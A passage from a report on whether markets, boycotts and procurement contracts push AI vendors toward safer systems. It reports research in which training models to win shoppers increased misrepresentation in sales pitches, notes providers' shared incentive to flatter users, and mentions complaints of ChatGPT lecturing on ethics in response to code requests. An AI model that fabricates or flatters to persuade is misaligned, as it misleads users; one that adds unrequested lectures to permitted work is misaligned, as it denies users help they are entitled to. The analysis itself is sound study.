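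They also checked whether real people shared the simulated shoppers' tastes. Thirty-eight valid participants compared pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after training with comments. They preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. The statistical test somewhat overstates the certainty of this result because it treated all 925 answers as independent, even though each participant gave about 25. The result supports the claim that training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but it does not show that people preferred misleading pitches, since very few of the model's pitches were misleading by the GPT-4o test.

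The experiment also left out many of the consequences that dishonest sellers face. No simulated shopper received the product, returned it or wrote a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. The results therefore suggest that rewarding persuasion can increase some kinds of inaccuracy when the audience can't check claims, by an amount that varies with the model and the audience. Qwen's sales pitches fit poorly with the idea of a bargain, because their rate of misrepresentation rose by 57% when training used only preferred versions, yet the model gained almost no customers.

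The company that controls a model can limit how its customers train it. El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, but the job failed OpenAI's checks. The service accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Competition among providers with different biases

Competition can also help users, in theory. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can do about as well with several misaligned AI systems as with one perfectly aligned system, if the systems' biases offset each other in a particular way.

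In their model, a user has to choose an action without knowing everything relevant about the world. Each of several AI providers has useful information but also has its own preferences about what the user does. The central assumption, which they call approximate market alignment, is that some weighted mix of the providers' preferences comes close to the user's:

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ ε

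Here u is the value of an outcome to the user, and U₁ to U_k are its values to the k providers. The weights w are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. The constant is c, and ε is the largest permitted error. The inequality has to hold for every action and every state of the world. No single provider has to share the user's preferences.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system wants the patient to do well but also wants the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. Some invented numbers show how the biases can cancel. Suppose each sponsor's system adds 0.2 to the value of its own drug:

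| Treatment | Benefit to the patient | Value to company A's system | Value to company B's system | Average minus 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's drug | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Company B's drug | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Generic with no sponsor | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

When the only options are the two branded drugs, averaging the two systems' preferences and subtracting 0.1 gives each drug's exact benefit to the patient, even though both systems are biased. With the generic included, the average ranks it below company A's drug even though it is the best treatment, and no choice of weights and constant recovers the true values of all three drugs. The systems favour different branded drugs, but both are biased against the generic, which neither sponsor sells.

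Collina and colleagues prove three results under this assumption. First, if a perfectly aligned system could teach the user her best action, she also learns it by consulting all the competing systems. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider could gain by changing its own system alone. Second, a user who reports her beliefs honestly and chooses well most of the time does nearly as well as she would with an aligned system, if such a system could teach her roughly what each action is worth. Third, a user who tests every system and then relies only on the one that serves her best also does nearly as well as she would with an aligned system. This third result needs no further assumption about how information is spread between her and the providers.

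The third result holds because a mix of the providers' preferences tracks the user's. If every system served her badly, an outcome much better for her would also be better for at least one provider. That provider could gain by offering a system that served her well and winning her business. The bad situation would therefore not last, as long as she could recognise the better system.

Collina and colleagues tested whether suitable mixes of language models exist by comparing the models' answers to opinion surveys with real people's answers. The best mix matched a person substantially better than any single model did. The best mix can never do worse than the best single model, because giving one model all the weight is itself a mix, so the useful finding is the size of the improvement. However, answering an opinion survey is very different from making a decision about medicine or benefits.

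The assumption fails when all the providers are biased in the same direction. Flattery may be an example, since every provider can gain from users who keep coming back. Adding providers helps only if their biases differ. The proofs also assume that each provider commits to a fixed way of conversing, as if it had released a single unchanging model, but a developer that hosts its model can change it after the customer has finished testing.

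The guarantee also covers only the user. If the user is the benefits office, competition could give it an assistant that serves the office almost perfectly. If the office prefers assistants that delay doubtful claims, the theorem, which does not account for the claimant's interests, implies that the office will get one.

The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions about what people know when they choose. El and Zou's shoppers see only two pitches, while Collina and colleagues' user knows how each system behaves and can work out how much it would help her. Real customers know more than those shoppers but less than that user, and whether competition improves or worsens what they get depends heavily on how much they can find out before they buy.

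### The QuitGPT boycott

In February and March 2026, many ChatGPT users tried to punish OpenAI through a campaign called QuitGPT. The News International's *ChatGPT or ‘QuitGPT’?* (2026) traces the campaign to early February. Its organisers objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, including to a group supporting President Trump. They also objected to US immigration authorities' use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen résumés.

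The campaign grew quickly at the end of February. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract on 27 February after a dispute over military use of its Claude models, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. A Reddit post calling on people to cancel ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes.

The most quoted figure is a 295% rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before, which the app-data company Sensor Tower reported in Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. One-star reviews rose 775%. Claude, which had ranked 124th in the US Apple App Store a month earlier, reached first place that Saturday. On 2 March its daily US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

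A rise of 295% means nearly four times as many uninstalls as on Friday. Sensor Tower gave no count, so the total could have been 4,000 or 400,000. The figure covers a single day, but uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged three times their previous 30-day level. Deleting the app does not cancel a subscription or close an account, and the person can keep using ChatGPT in a browser or reinstall the app later.

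Other measures in Lee's report changed less. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday but were down only 2% from the previous week, so some of the Saturday fall may have been the usual weekend lull. Visits to the ChatGPT website fell more, by 17% from the previous week. Claude's rapid growth also started from a small base, since Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's.

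Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people left for good. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* gives one figure in its headline. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal Raises Military AI Ethics*, an AI-generated summary on an incident tracker, gives over 1.5 million participants but does not explain the count. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, a commentary on the boycott, puts 10 million weekly users at about 1% of ChatGPT's total, so even 1.5 million permanent departures would be about 0.15%.

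The boycott may still have influenced OpenAI. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He also announced a contract amendment under which the government would not use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens. The timing suggests that the backlash mattered, but we can't tell from it how much was due to lost customers and how much to bad publicity. The amendment also concerned a government customer's use of the systems and did not make ChatGPT any safer for the people who were leaving it.

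The episode is also an imperfect test of whether the market rewards safety, because customers had mixed reasons for leaving. Besides objections to the donations and the Pentagon deal, Tom's Guide found complaints about the quality of ChatGPT's writing and about ethics lectures in response to requests for code. Some customers may therefore have left because they thought the product was too cautious. Those who left over the Pentagon deal were responding to a public quarrel between companies, which is far easier to see than a difference in how two models behave. Even the difference between the companies' terms was hard to judge, since Axios reports that the Defense Department had agreed to limits in OpenAI's deal similar to those Anthropic had demanded.

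### Whether the switching lasted

Claude kept most of its new audience at least through the spring, and added to it. The monthly briefs in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), from Apptopia, another app-data company, put Claude's share of daily US users among the leading chatbot apps at roughly 4% in February and 10% in March. Its share was 13.1% in April and about 17% in the June brief. ChatGPT's share fell from 45.3% in January to 38.1% in April. A boycott that faded within weeks would not produce this pattern. Axios had called the long-term effect unclear at the time.

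But ChatGPT had been losing share well before the Pentagon deal. According to Apptopia, its share of daily US users fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute and is readily available on Android phones and in Google's search engine, gained the most. An estimate of the boycott's effect has to subtract this existing decline, but the two cannot be separated cleanly using the published figures.

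It is also unclear whether Claude's new users were leaving ChatGPT. Apptopia concluded in its June brief that Claude was "not stealing consumers on mobile from ChatGPT". The share of ChatGPT's users who also used Claude rose only from 1.4% in January to 3.7% in May. Many of Claude's users may have been new to chatbot apps or may have added Claude to the ones they already had.

Advertising and product changes could also explain part of the growth. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's US advertising spending rose 1,184% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic had also introduced a way to import a user's saved memory from other services into Claude, which Lee mentions as a possible reason for the surge. Such a feature makes it easier to switch, which strengthens market discipline whatever the customer's reason for leaving.

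The new users did more than try Claude out. *Claude's App Revenue Is Up 2,500%* (Nelson, 2026) reports that worldwide downloads peaked at about 20 million in April and fell to 18 million in May, but monthly app revenue reached a new high in May, at an estimated $92 million. Data companies disagree about how heavily people use Claude. Apptopia (2026) ranks it ahead of ChatGPT in engagement per user, while Sensor Tower reports about 120 minutes a month for Claude and 215 for ChatGPT.

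ChatGPT remained by far the largest assistant. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) cites Sensor Tower figures that put ChatGPT's share of the global market at 46.4% at the end of May, compared with 10.3% for Claude, and its monthly users at more than 1.1 billion. The boycott probably helped make a smaller rival widely known, but the evidence that it drove many customers away from OpenAI is weak.

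### Whom users trust and what they would pay for

Jennifer Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) gives more detail on how ordinary customers choose. It reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants, with results weighted to match the population of AI users. Zou works for Profound, a marketing-analytics firm with a commercial interest in how consumers use these products. The participants came from an online panel, so they may be more comfortable with technology than other users.

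ChatGPT was the primary assistant for 58% of participants, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. A larger share, 34%, had used Claude in the past month, which fits the view that many had added it without giving up their previous assistant. About four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43% regularly used different assistants for different tasks.

Market share did not match trust. Among the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% placed Claude higher. Claude also ranked above Gemini, by 66% to 34%. If trust decided purchases, Claude's market share would be larger than 7%, though people familiar with both products are not typical of the market. Usefulness for a particular task seems to matter a lot, since Claude was the primary assistant for 33% of coding.

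Among people who had used Claude, 76% ranked it as one of their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had only heard of it. Zou describes this trust as "earned through use". Another explanation is that people who already trusted Claude were more likely to start using it, and Zou acknowledges that a single survey can't distinguish the two. In either case, the rankings measure how much people trust a provider, and a trusted assistant could still give unsafe advice.

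Zou also ran a choice experiment to find out what people would pay for privacy. Each participant chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option to refuse both. The plans varied randomly in price, whether humans might read the user's conversations, whether the company could train its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou then used a logit model to convert each feature's effect on choices into dollars by comparing it with the effect of price.

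| Feature | Estimated value per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. These are substantial sums for a consumer subscription, but nobody in the experiment paid them. People often say they would pay more for a benefit than they really would, and Zou treats the figures as relative valuations. More than 80% of participants were concerned about how companies used their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan because it offered better privacy.

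Lack of knowledge may explain part of that gap. Roughly 60% of participants did not know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats and history deletion, and knowledge predicted this behaviour better than a one-point difference in concern did. This is a correlation, and people who care about privacy may also look up the policy. Still, customers can't choose the more private assistant without knowing which one it is.

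Erlei and colleagues tested demand for that kind of information in an experiment with real money. The 610 participants could use an AI shopping assistant that earned them more but, in most groups, might leak their personal data to a seller, who would then offer them a worse deal. Participants later bid for a label that would reveal whether a new AI system handled data safely. The bidding method gave them a reason to bid what the label was worth to them, and on average they bid more than its calculated financial value.

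How precisely participants knew the risk also mattered. When they knew that the chance of a leak was exactly 30%, about half used the assistant, whether the threat was a leak or an ordinary surcharge of the same expected cost. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak put more of them off. Vague warnings about an AI product might therefore drive customers away from safe and unsafe suppliers alike. A reliable label could help customers choose safe suppliers, but the label in the experiment was always accurate, and Erlei and colleagues note that real privacy labels, such as Apple's, sometimes differ from what companies do.

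Zou's results also let us convert the invented units of the logit example roughly into dollars. In the choice experiment, an extra dollar a month lowered the probability of choosing a plan by about one percentage point. Near an even split, that corresponds to 0.04 units of value, so the safer assistant's inconvenience of 0.3 would be equivalent to a price increase of about $7.50 a month. A safety feature would more than make up for this if buyers valued it as highly as freedom from human review, but not if they valued it only as much as freedom from training.

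Privacy is a favourable case for market discipline, because the customer who pays for it also receives the protection. Neither Zou nor Erlei and colleagues asked anyone to pay for an assistant that treats a third person better. Many users also do not choose their own assistant. Zou found that only 28% of Copilot users with a paid plan had bought it themselves, while the rest had received it from an employer or school.

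## How organisations choose and contract for AI systems

An employer or school that provides an AI assistant chooses for everyone who works or studies there. Unlike an individual subscriber, it can also ask the vendor for test results, run a trial and negotiate terms. According to *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, the overwhelming majority of organisations buy the AI they use. Their choices could reward safer systems more strongly than a consumer boycott, but only if somebody asks about safety before the organisation commits to buying.

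*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), presented at the FAccT conference in 2025, is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities about how their cities buy AI. The interviews took place between December 2023 and June 2024, and most participants worked in technology departments. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, large cities were over-represented, and no vendors or residents took part. The study therefore provides better evidence of how AI purchases can go wrong than of how often they do.

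### The steps of a purchase

If the benefits office buys its assistant through open competition, the purchase goes through roughly six steps.

| Step | Who can take part | A safety question they can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the need | Managers, caseworkers, procurement staff | Which errors would hurt a claimant, and does this task need AI at all? |
| Shortlisting | Procurement staff, managers, engineers | Which bids are too unsafe to consider at any price? |
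| Checking the vendor's evidence | Engineers, security and privacy staff | On what cases did the vendor measure accuracy? |
| Contracting | Lawyers, procurement staff | What must the vendor tell us when the model changes? |
| Accepting | Engineers, caseworkers | How often is it wrong on our own cases? |
| Renewing or leaving | Managers, finance and procurement staff | Has it done well enough to keep, and could we manage without it? |

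The easiest of these questions to skip is whether the task needs AI. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer*, a guide for public buyers, gives procurement staff a role in defining how AI will be used, but they may have little guidance on how to do this. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) reviewed 16 pieces of British guidance, legislation and policy and found no clear or comprehensive account of how a local council should buy AI in the public interest. Vendors fill some of the gap. Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives had considerable influence over what city staff believed AI could do and what harm it might cause. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing with the vendor whether it might give people false information.

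Buyers also tend to let the vendor decide how staff will work with the system, according to *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026). The benefits office could instead require the assistant to show the date and page of every rule it cites. A caseworker could then notice an outdated income limit.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, who writes on procurement law, has a deeper objection to relying on procurement as a safeguard, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. The procurement office is expected to restrain the department that wants the AI system, but it normally acts on that department's behalf. If the director of a benefits office wants shorter queues, her procurement officer's job is to find a system that shortens them, and he is badly placed to tell her that claimants would be better off without it. Where this is true, a real check has to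 come from someone outside the department who has the power to refuse the system.

### Comparing bids

Cities often invite bids through a request for proposals, a document that sets out what they need. A procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues how her city had judged the bids for a past technology purchase. Ten employees each gave every vendor a score from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration.

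Safety can be one of the criteria, but its effect depends on its weight. Suppose one assistant scores 14 for price and features and 6 for safety, while a rival scores 11 and 13. If safety has weight w and everything else has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

Cheaper assistant: 14(1 − w) + 6w = 14 − 8w

Safer assistant: 11(1 − w) + 13w = 11 + 2w

The safer assistant wins only if the safety weight, w, is above 0.3. At 0.2, it loses by 12.4 to 11.4, even though its safety score is more than twice as high. If the office sets a minimum safety score of 8, the cheaper assistant is excluded whatever its price.

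Organisations that choose a language model directly, rather than as part of a finished product, face a similar problem. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers, about how they choose models. Any of these might be involved in the choice, depending on the project, and some teams wanted more political guidance on sensitive projects. Interviewees found public leaderboards confusing, and even technical staff struggled to say what a benchmark score meant for their own use. They also said that raw scores would tempt them to pick the top-scoring model over one that was just as good in practice and better on other values.

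Samson and colleagues therefore built a simpler overview of more than 30 models that rates their quality from 1 to 5. No model was best on everything. Models that answered more questions correctly were not necessarily better at indicating when they lacked an answer, so a benefits office that chose on accuracy alone could end up with an assistant that guesses. The interviews come from one city, whose researchers were designing a tool for its own staff, but non-specialists elsewhere would probably find the scores just as hard to interpret.

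### Checking the vendor's evidence

A buyer can ask the vendor to describe its system in writing. The GovAI Coalition, a network of US public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, publishes a form for this purpose called the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions about topics such as training data, performance and intended use.

The answers often lack detail. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Vendors described intended use fairly well, and 16 of the 39 received the top mark for it. But 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. On training data, 22 vendors received the lowest mark, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods".

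When vendors did report results, they never used a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not compare products. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". The benefits office might then get one wrong answer in ten, or many more or fewer if the vendor's test questions were unlike the office's cases.

The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, so a vendor with a low score may have tested its product well and kept the results private. Vendors have reasons to withhold results, since the coalition puts FactSheets in a public, searchable registry. Several treated theirs as advertising, including one that wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it, and vendors also worried about competitors and legal risk. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better as a conversation starter than as an assessment. For example, if a vendor writes that accuracy depends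 on the use, the agency can describe its own use and ask again.

Asking vendors for more information doesn't always help. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors had refused to disclose accuracy for different demographic groups, or whether they would train on city data, often citing intellectual property. Some employees who did get figures couldn't judge them. A privacy specialist whose city asked vendors for R-squared, a measure of how well a model fits its data, didn't know what value would be good enough. In *Procuring AI without understanding it*, Sanchez-Graells quotes British regulators' finding that buyers can lack the expertise to scrutinise algorithmic systems and that vendors may limit what they share.

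When a vendor refused to share information, the outcome depended partly on who had authority inside the city. One IT director, whose city required an AI review before any purchase, declined to buy after a vendor told her that basic performance information was "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

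A buyer with enough staff can rely less on vendors' claims. Chile's national digital agency built an internal environment to test them before committing to full deployment, according to AI Magazine's *How the Procurement Sector Can Use AI to its Advantage*.

### What state contracts contain

Buyers usually have the most influence when they sign the contract, often before they have used the system. Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to sign contracts before they could get past a vendor's paywall. Both sides usually started from templates written by their own lawyers. Once harms appeared, several employees regretted what they had agreed to. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to only five support calls.

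*How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, analyses AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Its opening refers to "thousands of state AI contracts", but its percentages come from 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts.

| Type of provision | Share of provisions | Average per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate, such as force majeure and indemnification | 77% | 13.5 |
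| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting duties | 5.3% | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 0.5 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 0.4 |

The averages are calculated from Kim and Kesari's figures. The percentages alone are weak evidence, because any contract contains a lot of boilerplate and a single strong audit clause could matter more than ten weak ones. The counts are more informative. About 90 provisions (2.4%) covered fairness and accountability, so even if each was in a different contract, over half of the 215 contracts had no such provision. Some of the boilerplate may also affect safety. Indemnification clauses determine who pays for certain losses, and one city official told Johnson and colleagues that he negotiated over whether the vendor would cover the city if someone sued it for bias.

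Kim and Kesari's main example is MiDAS, which Michigan bought in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Between 2013 and 2015 it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, and Kim and Kesari put its false-positive rate at 93%. The contract had no meaningful provision for independent audits, bias testing or algorithmic transparency, and neither did the contract for its replacement, which Michigan expects to cost about $78 million over ten years. Kim and Kesari argue that such clauses could have exposed the problem before it did so much harm. That is plausible, since an error rate that high would be obvious in even a small sample of cases. But an audit clause only helps if the agency uses it and acts on the findings.

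### Accepting a system and leaving it

Before it pays in full, the benefits office can run the assistant on old cases for which it already knows the right answer, but a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that the assistant is reliable. In a test of 50 randomly chosen cases, an assistant that is wrong in 5% of cases has about an 8% chance of getting them all right (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08), and one that is wrong in 1% of cases has a 61% chance. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error from the second assistant, the office needs about 300 cases. It may need many more if errors are concentrated in a small group, such as claimants with irregular income.

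Few buyers seem ready to test and monitor AI systems, and many would like someone else to do it. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still effective, but the vendor provided no evaluations and no advice on doing them, so staff had to invent their own measures. Other employees thought monitoring was the vendor's job. Johnson and colleagues disagree, arguing that vendors have little reason to report bad results and that city staff know better what residents need. In a benefits office, caseworkers are the obvious people to judge an acceptance test, since they know which mistakes would cost a claimant money.

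The office can reconsider again when the contract ends, but that may be years away. Kim and Kesari calculated an average length of seven years from a dataset of 621 state AI contracts compiled by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. By then, leaving may be difficult because staff have learned the vendor's software, sometimes without learning the process underneath, and the data a replacement would need may be hard to export.

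These switching costs affect safety as well as price. If leaving would cost the office $150,000, the vendor can refuse to add better error checks worth $100,000 to the office and still keep the contract. These figures leave out most of the harm to claimants. Dependence on a vendor can also make a system hard to question. Arkansas could not explain the details of a model that determined Medicaid benefits, and an agency in Idaho refused to disclose its benefits formula, saying it was the vendor's trade secret.

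It is harder to say how concentrated the market is. In EPIC's data, the ten largest vendors held contracts with a potential value of more than $715 million. Kim and Kesari give no total from which to calculate the vendors' market share, and potential value can exceed what a state ends up paying. The app-data companies' figures for ChatGPT and its rivals describe individual users, not what organisations buy. Buyers can also have fewer alternatives than the number of vendors suggests, because several products may run on the same model.

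The way governments buy favours suppliers they already use. Open Contracting Partnership (2025) reports that public bodies mostly buy off-the-shelf AI for lower-risk tasks and can often get it through their existing cloud or office software. States also share contracts through cooperative agreements, in which one state runs the competition and negotiates terms that other governments can adopt. More than four in five of the contracts in EPIC's data came through one such programme, NASPO ValuePoint. Sharing contracts gives the lead state more bargaining power than it would have alone, but if it doesn't ask for bias testing, dozens of governments may not get it.

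### How AI arrives without anyone choosing it

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI without a formal competition. They based this on employees' accounts and did not count purchases, but EPIC's data also suggest it, since governments that join a cooperative agreement do not run their own competition.

Cheap AI systems can avoid review because cities let staff buy low-priced items on a government card without one. One procurement director explained that such price limits are meant to "triage risk" by focusing on the most expensive projects. But an AI system's price can be a poor guide to its risk. An employee in one city used a free transcription tool that recorded people without a proper system of consent and might have passed residents' information to its maker. A caseworker who pastes a claimant's file into her personal chatbot account creates the same kind of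 risk without buying anything. Gifts can also avoid scrutiny, as when the data company Palantir donated predictive policing software to New Orleans.

AI can also arrive in an update to a product the organisation already has. According to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, vendors increasingly add AI features under existing contracts without telling city staff or the public. Six of the 19 employees in Johnson and colleagues' study described trouble switching off AI features in software their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but few organisations could give up their email and word-processing software over one unwanted feature.

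Anna Ida Hudig, Emma Marlene Kallina and Jatinder Singh found similar routes in Britain and the European Union in a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human–computer interaction. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the paper, lists 16 interviewees. About a third worked for public bodies, and most of the others were consultants, researchers or former officials. The interviewees described AI that suppliers had built into vehicles and traffic lights without declaring it, and pilot projects that buyers kept below the spending threshold that requires a full competition and then continued indefinitely. CHI 2026 map's *It's Just a Wild, Wild West*, a review of the paper, quotes the researchers' caution that their findings "are not statistically generalisable". The agreement with the American study still carries some weight because the two groups of interviewees worked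 under different procurement laws.

An Open Contracting Partnership article in the Living Library adds grants and academic partnerships to the list. It calls such use "shadow AI" and acknowledges that this can help teams move quickly.

Three of the seven American cities had responded by setting up a separate AI review that covered free tools as well as purchases. San José's privacy office approves low-risk systems quickly and asks for an impact assessment and a FactSheet only when the risk is high. Kim and Kesari report that the office does this without a dedicated budget line. But such a review starts when an employee submits a request, so it misses features added to software employees already use. Many organisations have no such process. In a poll by EDUCAUSE, a higher-education technology association, 44% of respondents from larger institutions said their procurement process accounted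 for AI products, compared with 27% from smaller ones.

### Workers and residents in the decision

Organisations buying AI systems have seldom involved the people those systems will affect. Davies (2025) acknowledges this in *Making the case for public participation in AI procurement* and argues that they should. Some organisations have tried, using different methods and giving participants different amounts of influence.

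Amsterdam consulted its staff through an advisory board and a survey. The board of nine employees, including a diversity officer and a sustainability officer, advised on what the city should look for in a language model. Seven of them rated ten values in a questionnaire, and inclusion and factual accuracy scored highest. The city put similar questions to users of its internal chatbot and received 429 replies. These users cared most about quality and accuracy, by a wide margin, and rated sustainability and inclusion much lower than the board had.

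The board's views prevailed in the final framework, where social bias and energy use shared first place and factual accuracy came third. Samson and colleagues used the larger survey mainly to check that they had not missed anything important, and recommend giving users' needs more weight in future. They suggest that users may not have known about the wider risks of language models. Users may also have understood better than the board how much trouble a wrong answer causes. The board's discussion of accuracy did change the framework, though. Members agreed that they could accept a model that failed to answer as long as it was honest about its limits, so the city added honesty as a separate measure. Everyone consulted worked for the city, so residents who might receive a biased or mistaken letter had no direct part.

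ai@cam's *Building AI for public services like public infrastructure* (2026) describes six months of work with people from across Cambridgeshire, who first helped to set the selection criteria for a local-government AI programme run by the University of Cambridge. Criteria can influence every later choice, whereas a consultation on a finished product usually can't. To find out whether these criteria led to different choices, the organisers could score the same applications against the criteria that officials would have used on their own.

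In some American cities, elected councils must approve every procurement contract, which gives the public an indirect say. Others have surveillance ordinances that provide for community oversight of certain technologies. Johnson and colleagues found that cities without privacy or surveillance policies were considerably more enthusiastic about AI for policing. Such policies may make officials more careful, but cities that are already careful may also be more likely to adopt them.

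Open Contracting Partnership's *Hacks for better AI procurement* points buyers to a toolkit by Connected by Data and TUC Wales on including workers' views. The benefits office would have a practical reason to use it, because caseworkers in the Los Angeles trial of a similar chatbot tended to use the chatbot less over time. A buyer would do better to learn why before signing a seven-year contract.

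### Contract terms that give a buyer influence

A contract can give a government office some control over an AI system after the sale. The GovAI Coalition publishes a ready-made addendum that requires vendors to have an incident response plan, fix AI incidents and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them. Neither Johnson and colleagues nor Kim and Kesari measured whether such terms led to fewer errors, so the argument for them is based on the problems that buyers have had without them.

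The most useful contract term is probably the right to test the system, before the contract takes effect and for as long as it lasts. The office could keep a set of 300 old cases that the vendor has never seen and run the system on them whenever it likes. This requires only the ability to ask questions and record the answers, not the model's weights or training data, so a vendor can't easily refuse on grounds of trade secrecy.

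Because an earlier test is weak evidence of how an assistant will behave after a change, the office needs notice of changes to the model, the product company's instructions or the rulebooks. It also needs enough time to rerun its cases and a right to stay on the old version if the new one does worse. Kim and Kesari would also require the vendor to update its fact sheet whenever it retrains the model or the system's use changes. The product company can only give notice of changes it knows about. If it rents the model from a developer that makes unannounced changes, it cannot reliably keep its promise to the office unless the developer has made it a matching promise.

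The office would learn about failures elsewhere from incident reports. If the assistant misreads a rule on student income in one county, every other customer with the same rule has reason to check its files. The contract has to define an incident broadly enough to include a wrong answer that a caseworker caught in time, or the vendor may report only cases that ended in a complaint. Open Rights Group (2026), a British digital rights organisation, wants incident reporting to be mandatory, which would spare each buyer from negotiating for it.

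These rights are weak if the office can't act on the problems it learns about. It needs the right to switch off the assistant without losing the rest of the software, to stop paying while a serious fault remains, and to take its data with it in a usable form. Shorter contracts also help. Kim and Kesari propose the rule "no test, no renewal", and Open Rights Group proposes sunset clauses, under which permission to use a system ends on a fixed date unless someone makes the case for continuing. The office also has to keep its old procedure working, because the right to suspend the assistant is of little use if nobody remembers how to process a claim without it.

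Vendors may still refuse. Johnson and colleagues heard many accounts of companies that would not amend their terms. A vendor can easily ignore one small benefits office, but larger groups of buyers have a better chance of changing the terms. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the GovAI Coalition had more than 150 member agencies in March 2024, and Kim and Kesari put the number at 900 two years later. The cooperative contracts that many states use may offer the best opportunity, since one lead state could obtain testing rights for dozens of governments in a single negotiation. The lead state has to ask for those rights before it signs, because the governments that join later often accept the terms as they stand.

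## How governments use contracts to set model behaviour

A vendor loses little money by turning down one small benefits office, but far more by turning down the United States government. In 2026 the federal government used this leverage to write rules about AI models into its standard contract terms and to try to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of Claude.

### A customer that can write the rules

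The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other federal agencies buy goods and services, and it can put the same clause in all of them. *AI For GSA Contractors* (2026), a law-firm article on the legal news site Mondaq, reports that companies already on GSA's main schedule of contracts have 60 days to accept a change of this kind. A vendor that objects therefore risks all its sales through that contract, not just one office's order.

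The government can also influence companies it doesn't buy from. If a clause makes a product's seller responsible for the model inside it, the seller will want matching promises from the model's developer. A developer that gets many such requests may change the model for every customer rather than maintain a separate version for government work.

Unlike a private buyer, a government can also threaten a reluctant vendor with legal powers unrelated to the purchase, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

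### What GSA proposed in March

GSA's draft contract clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published on 6 March 2026, would have given federal agencies many of the rights that local buyers often fail to obtain. Agencies could have tested the live system at any time with their own questions, without showing those questions to the vendor, and suspended it for poor performance. Vendors would have had to make a reasonable effort to offer a new model alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version, so that agencies could compare the two. They would also have had to tell the agency within seven days about any change that materially increased bias or weakened safety guardrails.

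Contractors had to report confirmed or suspected incidents within 72 hours and send daily updates until each incident was resolved. GSA took its definition of an incident from a federal information-security law, so this duty mainly covered breaches of data and systems. Contractors probably would not have had to report an assistant that gave a caseworker the wrong income limit.

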